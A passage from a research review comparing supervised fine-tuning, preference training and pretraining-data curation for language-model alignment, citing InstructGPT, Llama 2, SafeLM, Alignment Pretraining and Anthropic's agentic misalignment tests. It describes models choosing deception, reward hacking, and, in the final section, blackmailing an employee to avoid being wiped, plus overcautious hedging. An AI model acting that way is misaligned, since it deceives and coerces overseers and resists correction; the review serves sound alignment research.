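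The SFT model had no preference training, so the result shows that these demonstrations couldn't fully replace it. The result can't show whether better demonstrations would have narrowed the gap, because both models learned from the same ones. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0++ collections. Running RLHF on those models would have shown whether the gain from preference training depends on the quality of the fine-tuning data.

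The SFT model was also a fairly weak baseline. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt 71% of the time, about as often as they preferred it to the SFT model. By that measure, training on 13,000 demonstrations helped little more than a well-written prompt, although the SFT model beat the prompted model in the team's overall results. Preference data had also influenced the SFT model, because the team used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.

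RLHF had drawbacks too. It lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading and translation, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF updates. The model also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The team suspected they had caused this by telling contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

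A year later, Meta's Llama 2 team accepted much of the case for small, careful datasets but still invested heavily in preference data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team set aside millions of outside demonstrations because many lacked variety and quality. Replacing them with a smaller set from its own contractors notably improved the model. The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and compared its experience to LIMA's. It then collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

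Meta made the shift because, in a check of 180 examples, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the contractors'. Imitating more contractors could then hardly improve the model, but contractors could still choose the better of two answers it had produced. Good demonstrations had therefore made further demonstrations less valuable, but Meta evidently didn't think they had made preference data less valuable. The decision is evidence only of what Meta expected, because Meta did not compare the gain from RLHF after good demonstrations with the gain after poor ones.

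Llama 2's RLHF went through five versions, with contractors supplying new comparisons of model answers every week. Up to the fourth version, the team used only rejection sampling, in which a reward model picked the best answers for fine-tuning. Only the largest model generated these answers, and the smaller ones learned from the selections. Much of what Meta called RLHF was therefore fine-tuning on curated data. That blurs the line between fine-tuning and preference training, but the reward model that selected the data had to be trained on the contractors' comparisons.

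The method could also make the model lose skills. The third version, for example, had become worse at writing rhyming poems, so the team began adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The team reports considerable improvement but gives no figures.

### Unfamiliar prompts and less varied answers

Users often ask for things that no training example resembles. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF's advantage holds on such out-of-distribution prompts. They compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT alone and after SFT followed by RLHF. They also tested "best-of-16", in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one. This method uses preference data without changing the SFT model.

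For summarisation, the models learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and the reward model from about 64,000 comparisons. The team tested them on more Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, the team tested models from the AlpacaFarm project on prompts like those in training, on a broader public set, and on prompts that each contained several dependent steps. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

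RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but that doesn't show it generalised better, because a model can start ahead and still lose just as much ground on unfamiliar prompts. The two models' scores fell by similar amounts on news articles and on the broader public prompts, but the RLHF model held up much better on the multi-step instructions. Direct comparisons also shifted about 3.5 percentage points in RLHF's favour on the broader public prompts. The evidence for better generalisation is therefore strongest on one difficult set of instructions, although the paper's abstract makes the claim more broadly.

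Best-of-16 beat plain SFT on both summarisation and instruction following, and it beat RLHF on summarisation but not on instruction following. The SFT model could therefore already produce good answers, and the gain may have come from selecting them. A developer could skip preference training and select answers this way while the assistant is in use, but generating 16 answers for every request is expensive.

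In the instruction-following comparison, Kirk and colleagues removed preference training from the student model, but the student still learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had itself been through RLHF. Many SFT-only models have a similar dependence. The small reasoning datasets built from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, for example, also came from a model that had already been through the later stage of training.

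Comparisons can also be misleading if people write the data for one method and a model writes the data for the other. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided this in *Balancing the Budget* by using either human data for both methods or synthetic data for both on each task.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect RLHF to work on new prompts. It proves an error bound for a simplified, linear reward model and data that covers the relevant features. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, so four times as much data halves it. But the bound covers only RLHF, so it can't explain why RLHF would generalise better than SFT.

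The gains in quality came with less variety. Kirk and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and comparing their wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but no less varied in logical content. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced both quality and variety.

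This finding applies mainly to short summaries. When the team first looked at the instruction-following models, they saw no meaningful difference, but they suspected that their measures worked poorly on longer answers. SFT can also affect variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

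Variety matters to someone who wants ten story ideas and to developers who plan to train the model further. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight independent attempts include at least one success 57% of the time, but eight identical attempts do so only 10% of the time. A preference stage that makes the model repeat itself could therefore make later training with checkable rewards less effective.

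### Curated data in a modern pipeline

Sencar and colleagues ran one of the most relevant recent experiments, using the demonstrations and preference pairs that their experts had built around Islamic traditions. They trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that had been further pretrained on Arabic and English text. All three went through SFT on about three million general demonstrations and DPO on about 190,000 general preference pairs. The first version used no expert data, the second added the 2,800 expert demonstrations, and the third added both those demonstrations and the 5,400 expert pairs.

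Three senior experts compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only vs. added demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| General data only vs. added demonstrations and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Added demonstrations vs. added demonstrations and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

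Only about one in a thousand SFT examples was an expert demonstration, yet these demonstrations made a large difference. Adding the expert pairs made a small further difference that was not statistically significant. This is a good reason for a developer with a similar goal and a small budget to write the demonstrations first.

But the experiment never removed preference training, since even the "SFT-Only" model went through DPO on all the general pairs. It tests whether expert preference pairs add anything to expert demonstrations. A fourth model, trained on the expert pairs but not the expert demonstrations, would have shown whether the demonstrations reduced the value of the pairs. Without it, the results don't establish whether the two datasets are substitutes or complements.

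The preference pairs and the demonstrations may well overlap. Experts had written the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs, and the model had already learned most of those answers from the demonstrations. The main new information was the rejected answers, which came from several models. Preference data collected on the finished SFT model's own mistakes might have added more.

The comparison also had little power to detect a modest gain. When the experts compared the two models with expert data, they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, and they reached no majority verdict on a quarter of the prompts. Results on some prompts even suggest that the expert pairs did harm. When the experts compared the third version with the general one, two of the three judged both answers failures on some prompts. On most of those prompts, they had not judged both answers failures when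 comparing the general version with the one that had only the added demonstrations.

The gain from the demonstrations should also be treated with caution. Answers averaged 340 words with them and 152 without, and longer answers won more often. The experts wanted more context and explanation, so some extra length was part of the goal, but the study can't separate this wish for context from a general liking for long answers. Length doesn't affect the comparison between the two models with expert data, because their answers were about equally long. Another reason for caution is that the experts had helped define the standard and build the data.

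### Reasoning and checkable rewards

Tülu 3, the open assistant that Geng and colleagues later retrained on weak preference pairs, improved with each stage of training. DPO on its original preference pairs added about six points to the 8-billion-parameter model's average score. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), further training with checkable rewards then improved its results on tests of school mathematics, competition mathematics and following explicit constraints. The developers chose the final version partly by its results on two of these three tests, so the gains from this last stage probably look somewhat larger than they were.

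So preference training helped after SFT on a large, carefully assembled dataset, and checkable rewards helped after both. But the final runs all started from DPO models, so they can't show whether checkable rewards would have achieved as much without DPO. The last stage also used preference data indirectly, because the developers built its value model from a reward model fitted to preference data. The value model estimates during training how well an unfinished answer is likely to score.

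In January 2025, DeepSeek tried the reverse of LIMA with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, training a very large base model without SFT or preference training and rewarding it for correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for DeepSeek-R1 the developers first fine-tuned on several thousand worked examples. They also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness later in training. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without SFT demonstrations, but it needed both demonstrations and preference training to become a general-purpose assistant.

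When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that SFT and DPO could constrain a model so much that it explored too little during later reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. The company removed more than half of its SFT data, which other Llama models had judged easy, and fine-tuned lightly on the rest. It then ran reinforcement learning and finished with a light round of DPO. If Meta was right, heavy SFT partly substitutes for reinforcement learning, since more SFT makes later reinforcement learning less useful. But Meta's announcement gave no scores comparing results with and without these changes, and the company still used preference training.

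Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how good the early demonstrations need to be, using a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They sorted the model's real mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or skipping a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct worked solutions and carried each one through to a wrong final answer. In other versions, only the reasoning or only the final answer was wrong.

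The team produced one correct dataset and 360 flawed ones, which varied in the type of mistake, its position and the share of corrupted examples. They fine-tuned a model on each, then trained it further with rewards for right answers. They also tried tiny datasets that could teach almost nothing except a layout. One example gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26, in the same format as a real solution. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

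| Demonstrations used in SFT | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.0% |
| Correct worked solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Worked solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight simple sums with correct answers | | 60.9% |
| Eight simple sums with wrong answers | | 69.3% |

The quality of the worked solutions greatly affected accuracy before reinforcement learning but hardly affected it afterwards. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the worst flawed dataset, the model solved almost no problems. After reinforcement learning, no model trained on a flawed dataset scored more than two points below the one trained on correct solutions. Across all the datasets, accuracy after SFT had essentially no correlation with final accuracy.

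Reinforcement learning was thus a substitute for careful curation in teaching correct reasoning, but it worked better when SFT had already taught the layout. Eight examples nearly doubled the final accuracy that reinforcement learning could reach. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis in one respect, since a few examples were enough to teach the format.

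The 35% score may understate how well the model reasoned without SFT. The team counted an answer as correct only if it appeared in an exact format at the end, and the model without SFT formatted its solutions poorly. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1%, and the other models were less than ten points ahead. Some of the benefit of the eight examples probably came from getting the model to put correct answers in a format the scoring program accepted.

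The advantage of the wrong sums over the correct solutions is harder to trust. The eight wrong sums led to a score eight points higher than the eight correct ones. Wrong arithmetic is unlikely to teach a model better than right arithmetic, which suggests that results vary considerably between sets of examples or training runs. Still, with that one exception, the layout-only sets beat the correct worked solutions at every size up to 256 examples, so the broader pattern may be real. The team suggests that long training on detailed solutions left the model less able to find better methods, which would agree with Meta's account of Llama 4.

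None of these models had any preference training. Instead, the team used checkable rewards, scoring every attempt against GSM8K's correct answers. Training could tolerate flawed worked solutions only because the answer key was accurate. The experiment also covers only one small model and one set of problems. A request for career advice or a short story has no answer key, so people or a model would have to judge the answers to correct the effects of bad demonstrations in a similar way.

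Developers' current practice is similarly divided. The K2 Team left preference pairs out of its largest model's training, while *Rufus-Air* reports a final training stage that used human feedback. A pipeline without DPO can still include a lot of preference training in effect if a language model grades open-ended answers during reinforcement learning, as one does for Olmo 3.

### Safety

The early evidence on safety is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues had raters assess how GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT continued 1,729 prompts from a test of toxic language. The SFT model was the least toxic, but raters also liked its continuations least and found them the least connected to the prompts. The team suspected that it was writing very short or broken text. A model can score well on safety because its answers are of little use, and preference training may have removed some of that accidental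 safety.

InstructGPT's developers had also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, even if a user asked for something harmful. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Preference training produced the behaviour its data rewarded, and it might have undone the effect of better safety demonstrations beforehand.

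Meta collected safety comparisons for Llama 2 and trained a separate reward model on them, because it was hard for one model to score both helpfulness and safety well. In the final form of RLHF, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score for prompts likely to draw unsafe answers and for any answer with a safety score below a cutoff. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. Preference training with this signal will reduce unsafe answers but not reliably eliminate them.

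Comparisons can also lack a safe answer to learn from. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, and contractors still had to choose one. Their choice could teach the reward model which answer was less harmful, but not what a good refusal looks like. A demonstration can show that, which is a reason to expect safety demonstrations and preference data to complement each other. Neither InstructGPT nor Llama 2 tested this by varying the quality of the safety demonstrations and measuring how much RLHF improved each resulting model.

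Developers can also use a reward model to select the best of 16 answers while the assistant is in use. Kirk and colleagues suggest that recognising toxic text is probably easier than never producing it, so this method, called best-of-16, may suit safety well if the reward model works on unfamiliar prompts. The developer skips preference training for the assistant but still has to collect preference data for the reward model. If all 16 answers are unsafe, the reward model can only select the least bad one unless the developer also lets it reject them all.

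Checkable rewards protect less against demonstrations of bad conduct than against demonstrations with mathematical errors. In the GSM8K experiment, reinforcement learning corrected mistakes that changed the final answer, because those mistakes lowered the reward. If a demonstration had taught the model to insult the user while solving the problem correctly, the insults would not have lowered the reward, and the habit would probably have lasted. A developer who replaces preference training with checkable rewards therefore has more reason to curate the demonstrations for conduct, even if arithmetic errors in them hardly matter.

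## Does careful data before fine-tuning shape the finished model?

Most of the experiments so far started with an existing base model and changed the training that followed. A developer who controls pretraining can also curate the pretraining text. Several research teams argue that this has an especially large effect because later stages can't fully undo what a model has already learned. Their experiments show that early data clearly affects the finished model. The evidence that the very earliest data matters most is much weaker, and in some experiments, simply removing bad text made the model less safe.

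### Preferences in the pretraining text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal details such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. In the most successful method, conditional training, the team put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment according to its score, then trained as usual. The model learned from all the text and also learned which kind of text followed each marker. When the team prompted the model with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

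The team also trained models with the markers added only for the last half or last tenth of training. On personal details, the fault score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. When another model searched for prompts that drew out personal details, it needed ten rounds to make the model trained with markers throughout do as badly as a model given them late did after one.

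A later start also meant fewer marked tokens, so these differences may come from quantity rather than timing. Korbak and colleagues concluded that alignment is closely tied to the amount of feedback. They left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because their attempts at it did worse than SFT, so the study doesn't show that early markers beat a well-executed RLHF stage. Conditional training also needs a score for every segment, so it moves something like preference data into pretraining rather than removing the need for it.

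Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a broader set of changes to a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then into articles that explain the moral point. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When the model generates text, a search method drops any candidate continuation that makes the tag likely to come next.

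The attack success rate, which is how often a model complies with harmful requests, was 44% for the ordinary base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After SFT that included safety examples, all the models' rates were near zero. The differences returned when the team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful. A developer who tested the models only before this last step would have concluded that early curation added nothing.

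| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and the search method | 8.4% |

Safety behaviour from SFT was evidently fragile, and early data made it sturdier. This matters to any developer whose customers fine-tune the model. Warning tags also worked better when they were added early. After mathematics fine-tuning, the rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in the instruction data, though the early version again involved far more tagged text. None of these models had preference training, so the study compares early curation with safety demonstrations and does not show whether RLHF or DPO would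 have made the refusals last.

### Why deleting bad text can fail

The most surprising result, in the table's second row, is that a model trained only on the safest text was easier to misuse after fine-tuning than one trained on ordinary web text. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Deleting data can also damage general language modelling. In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, filtering did more of this damage than any other method on two of the three tasks, although it reduced faults about as well as conditional training did.

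*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial world to show another way deletion can fail. In this world, drugs cause outcomes, and the only forbidden knowledge is how to bring about a harmful outcome on purpose. It is acceptable to state that drug B leads to heart failure, because a patient may need to know it, but not that one can cause heart failure with drug B. The team pretrained 135-million-parameter models on text from this world, taught them to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on harmless data.

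Even when the team had deleted every forbidden statement, the models gave harmful answers to 43.2% of harmful requests after this fine-tuning. A model trained on descriptions of what drug B does can infer the drug from the outcome. When the team deleted every mention of harmful outcomes, the rate fell to almost zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. When the team rewrote the forbidden statements to call the outcome dangerous, the rate was 62.0%. That seems to conflict with SafeLM's results, but the model could probably still learn from the rewritten statements which drug to use.

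Li and colleagues' own method adds a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of pretraining text, and ends the text after an unsafe one. This cut the rate to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%. Korbak and colleagues had put their markers before each passage, which lets a developer ask for good text. Putting the verdict afterward trains the model to check what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe. In a test on real web text with 1.7-billion-parameter models, the method also resisted attacks better than SafeLM. However, the fine-tuning answers contained the same verdicts, so these results reflect the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning.

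### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text also contains a lot about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such material becomes more likely to behave like the AIs it describes when told that it is an AI assistant. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

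The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model got the ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed an AI in a high-stakes situation. In the third model's documents the AI chose a harmful action, and in the fourth's it chose the action its developers would want. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, and usually explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

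The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals in the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The team held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would extend to new situations.

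| Base model's pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Deleting ordinary discussion of AI helped here, unlike deletion in the studies of harmful requests, but adding good examples helped much more. Bad examples did little harm, and the harm didn't spread to the held-out questions. The title's claim about misalignment therefore rests mainly on the benefit of the deletion.

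All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, modelled on Olmo 3's, with data that included about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed by system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

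This experiment almost provides the four scores needed to test for substitution. SFT, DPO and the system prompt together lowered the ordinary model's score from 45% to 34%, but they didn't improve the treated model, which began and ended at 9%. Taken at face value, these results show that the early documents did everything the later stages could do on this test, and much more.

However, the safety examples in the later stages were mostly about misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous instructions, while the questions were about deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates comparison with ordinary post-training. A fair comparison would need preference pairs about the same situations as the documents. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT.

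Two of the results don't fit a simple account of early influence. The treated model became slightly more misaligned during post-training, as did several variants, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the mismatch in the safety data. More surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI was better aligned than the ordinary model after post-training. They suggest that a model may be easier to correct if it has learned clearly what bad behaviour is, which would be consistent with the finding that deleting data weakened SafeLM's refusals. If so, developers can't judge pretraining data by how the base model behaves, because the model that is better aligned before post-training may not be better aligned afterwards.

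Multiple choice is also a weak test of behaviour. A model that picks the better of two described actions may only have learned what the approved answer looks like, and it might act differently when given real tools and a long task. The held-back questions guard against memorised situations, but they have the same author and format as the rest. Each model was trained only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The team also found that the treatment did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

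After post-training, the model given good documents throughout scored modestly lower on average than the ordinary model, at 45% versus 49% over seven tests. Some losses were larger, including 11 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 11 on easy science questions. Some of this may be chance variation between runs, which the team lacked the resources to measure.

### Is earlier better?

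If early data had a special effect, documents inserted near the end of base-model training should have worked less well. Tice and colleagues tested this by training more models. They added the synthetic documents to one model's training data only during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base-model training, and to another's in a short extra phase that made up the last 1%. Each was trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly a tenth as much as the original treated model.

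Before post-training, the late documents had a larger effect than the same kind of documents spread throughout. After post-training, the model with documents throughout made the fewest misaligned choices (13.2%), but the model that got them in the last 1% was close, at 15.2%. (These rates are higher than the earlier 9%, presumably because these tests omitted the helpful system prompt.) The late treatments lowered the average capability score by two points instead of four, though both approaches lowered the MMLU score by six. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without pretraining again from scratch, and can try several versions of the documents on one base model.

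One reader of the *Alignment Pretraining* post on LessWrong, which presented an earlier version of the study, asked whether the effect comes from the order of the data or its content. The reader suggested fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same synthetic documents, then putting it through post-training and further SFT. The model treated in the last 1% resembles the first part of that control, and its result suggests that content matters more than order.

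In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three were given SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags, either from the start of training, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. The two that started later trained only on safe text until then, and the fourth did so throughout.

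The best time to start the interventions depended on how the team generated answers. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and least safe when trained on safe text throughout. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the strongest results. With the search method that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. But later starts did better against prompts optimised to break each model, even with that method.

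An earlier start also gave a model more intervention data in total, but the earliest start didn't always give the best result, so quantity wasn't all that mattered. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can absorb safety lessons. The average capability score was slightly higher with earlier starts, at 37.2% for the earliest and 36.1% for safe text throughout, so delay didn't obviously improve ability.

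The study can't show whether early exposure to bad text does lasting damage, because every model with a delayed start was first trained on safe text. Testing that would require training a model on ordinary web text first and adding the interventions later. None of the models had preference training.

### Can later fine-tuning catch up on reasoning?

The clearest attempt to make up for a lack of early data with later training concerns reasoning, not safety. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model got no special reasoning data. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers, which developers normally save for SFT. One of the three got 1.2 million carefully made examples with long solutions, one got a much larger and more varied collection of uneven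 quality, and one got both.

The team then fine-tuned all four on the careful examples. They also gave the model without reasoning data twice as much fine-tuning, to test whether SFT could make up for the lack. The tests after SFT were harder, so the two columns below aren't comparable.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
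| None, then twice as much SFT | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small and careful | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large and varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the SFT data raised the baseline's score by about four points, but the baseline still scored lower than even the weakest model with early reasoning data. (The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points, but it seems to measure from 26.6, the baseline's average over several fine-tuning sets, rather than from its score on this one.) The gap also remained after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, when the model pretrained on both collections averaged 56.7 and the baseline averaged 37.9. On the 2024 AIME contest problems, they scored 45% and 12%, respectively.

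In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, by contrast, reinforcement learning almost erased the difference between models trained on good and bad SFT data. The two results are compatible because Misra's models all shared one base model, which could already solve many of the problems given enough attempts. A base model trained on very little worked reasoning will produce fewer right answers to reinforce.

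The conclusion that SFT can't catch up is still too strong. The early reasoning data came to 200 billion tokens, so doubling the SFT set may still have given the baseline less reasoning data in total. The comparison shows that a feasible amount of extra fine-tuning was not enough, but not that a given example teaches more when it appears early in training.

Data quality also mattered more during SFT than during pretraining, contrary to the slogan that it matters most at the start. In pretraining, the varied collection beat the careful one by nine points. But models with early reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the careful examples, compared with 31.5 after fine-tuning on the varied collection. The careful examples did, however, leave the models 11 points worse at following instructions. Adding the careful examples to the varied ones in pretraining made no difference to the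 base model's average, but it led to a gain of about four points after SFT.

### Why early training persists

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation. They report that an aligned model tends to drift back towards its pretraining behaviour when someone fine-tunes it further, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data, with limited capacity to share among its datasets. Let $D_1$ be the large pretraining set and $D_2$ the small alignment set, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits each. When someone adds a little unrelated data, in an amount $l$ relative to $D_2$, both fits get worse, at rates related by

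$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the order of". Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one, and a dataset's size plays the part of stiffness. Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT, so $k$ is roughly 140. On this theory, a small disturbance would wear away what the model learned in SFT something like 140 times as fast as what it learned before.

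This fits what happened to SafeLM. Fine-tuning on mathematics weakened the safety training in both models, and each moved back towards its pretraining behaviour, which in SafeLM's case was already fairly safe. But the theory considers the size of each dataset and ignores the order, treating the model as if it had trained on all of them together, so it gives early data no advantage over late data. It also can't easily explain why the effect of 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI survived 4 billion tokens of SFT, since by size alone the documents should have had less influence than the SFT data.

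A simpler explanation for that result is that the later stages hardly touched the subject. SFT data on chat, science and refusals contains little that would change how a model chooses between obeying its developers and deceiving them. Anthropic ran a related test with synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. The documents made models more or less prone to reward hacking, depending on their slant, and the change often lasted through later training. Anthropic has also proposed using such documents to explain a model's intended character before fine-tuning.

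Preference training may preserve early differences even when it addresses the subject. In the ideal case, it only reweights the answers a model already gives, so a model that starts out better also finishes better. The ordinary model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 34%, which means its odds of making one were multiplied by about 0.63. The same factor would take a model from 9% to about 6%. The gap between the two models would shrink in percentage points, but the ratio of their odds would stay the same. Real training is less tidy, but differences can persist in this way without the model resisting training.

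Early training may also affect how well a model distinguishes safe text from harmful text. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using a model's internal activations. The classifiers did better when the interventions had started earlier, particularly with warning tags. Later training can build on this clearer distinction. But the models that had it weren't always the safest in use, so recognising harm and avoiding it are partly separate skills.

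It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. Ji and colleagues report that elasticity grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data, which would make early curation more important for these models. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* introduces its own preliminary experiments by noting that earlier work hadn't tested whether synthetic documents about AI still have an effect at that scale, after extensive training in reasoning, or when a model acts on its own over many steps.

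*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post, raises the worry that a more capable model could recognise the synthetic stories as an attempt to manage it and come to distrust the people who wrote them. No experiment has shown this, and the model would probably have to understand its own situation before post-training began. One suggestion in the discussion is to tell the model openly what the stories are for. Another is to repeat real documents that show people and AI cooperating, though there may be too few to make up 1% of a pretraining set.

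## What makes an alignment example good?

LIMA used 13 examples to teach a model to handle harmful requests, but never compared them with 13 worse ones. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic made that kind of comparison for a harder problem, how an AI agent behaves when it has a motive to misbehave. They varied the quality of the answers in the training data and measured how often the trained model did something seriously wrong. Examples that showed only the right choice helped a little, and examples that also gave good reasons for it helped much more.

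### An agent with a motive

The test comes from Anthropic's *agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study whose code the company published so that others could repeat it. A language model works as an agent inside a fictional company, where it can do things like read and send emails. Its instructions give it a strong goal, and it has an unethical way to protect that goal. In one scenario, the goal is to serve American interests, and the model learns from emails that new management has decided to wipe it and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to expose him. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

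Researchers call a planted temptation like this a honeypot, and the misalignment rate is how often the model gives in to it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both models before publishing the scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included the published descriptions.

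The team first asked why the Claude 4 models had misbehaved. They concluded that it was mainly because of a gap in the safety training, which was mostly RLHF on ordinary chats without tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, the team found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Extensive preference training had therefore not prevented the problem, because its data didn't cover the kinds of situations where the models misbehaved.

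### The right choice, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on dilemmas much like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, then used a language model to keep only the transcripts in which the AI resisted misbehaving. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered its misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, so about two-thirds of the misconduct remained even though every example showed correct behaviour in a very similar situation.

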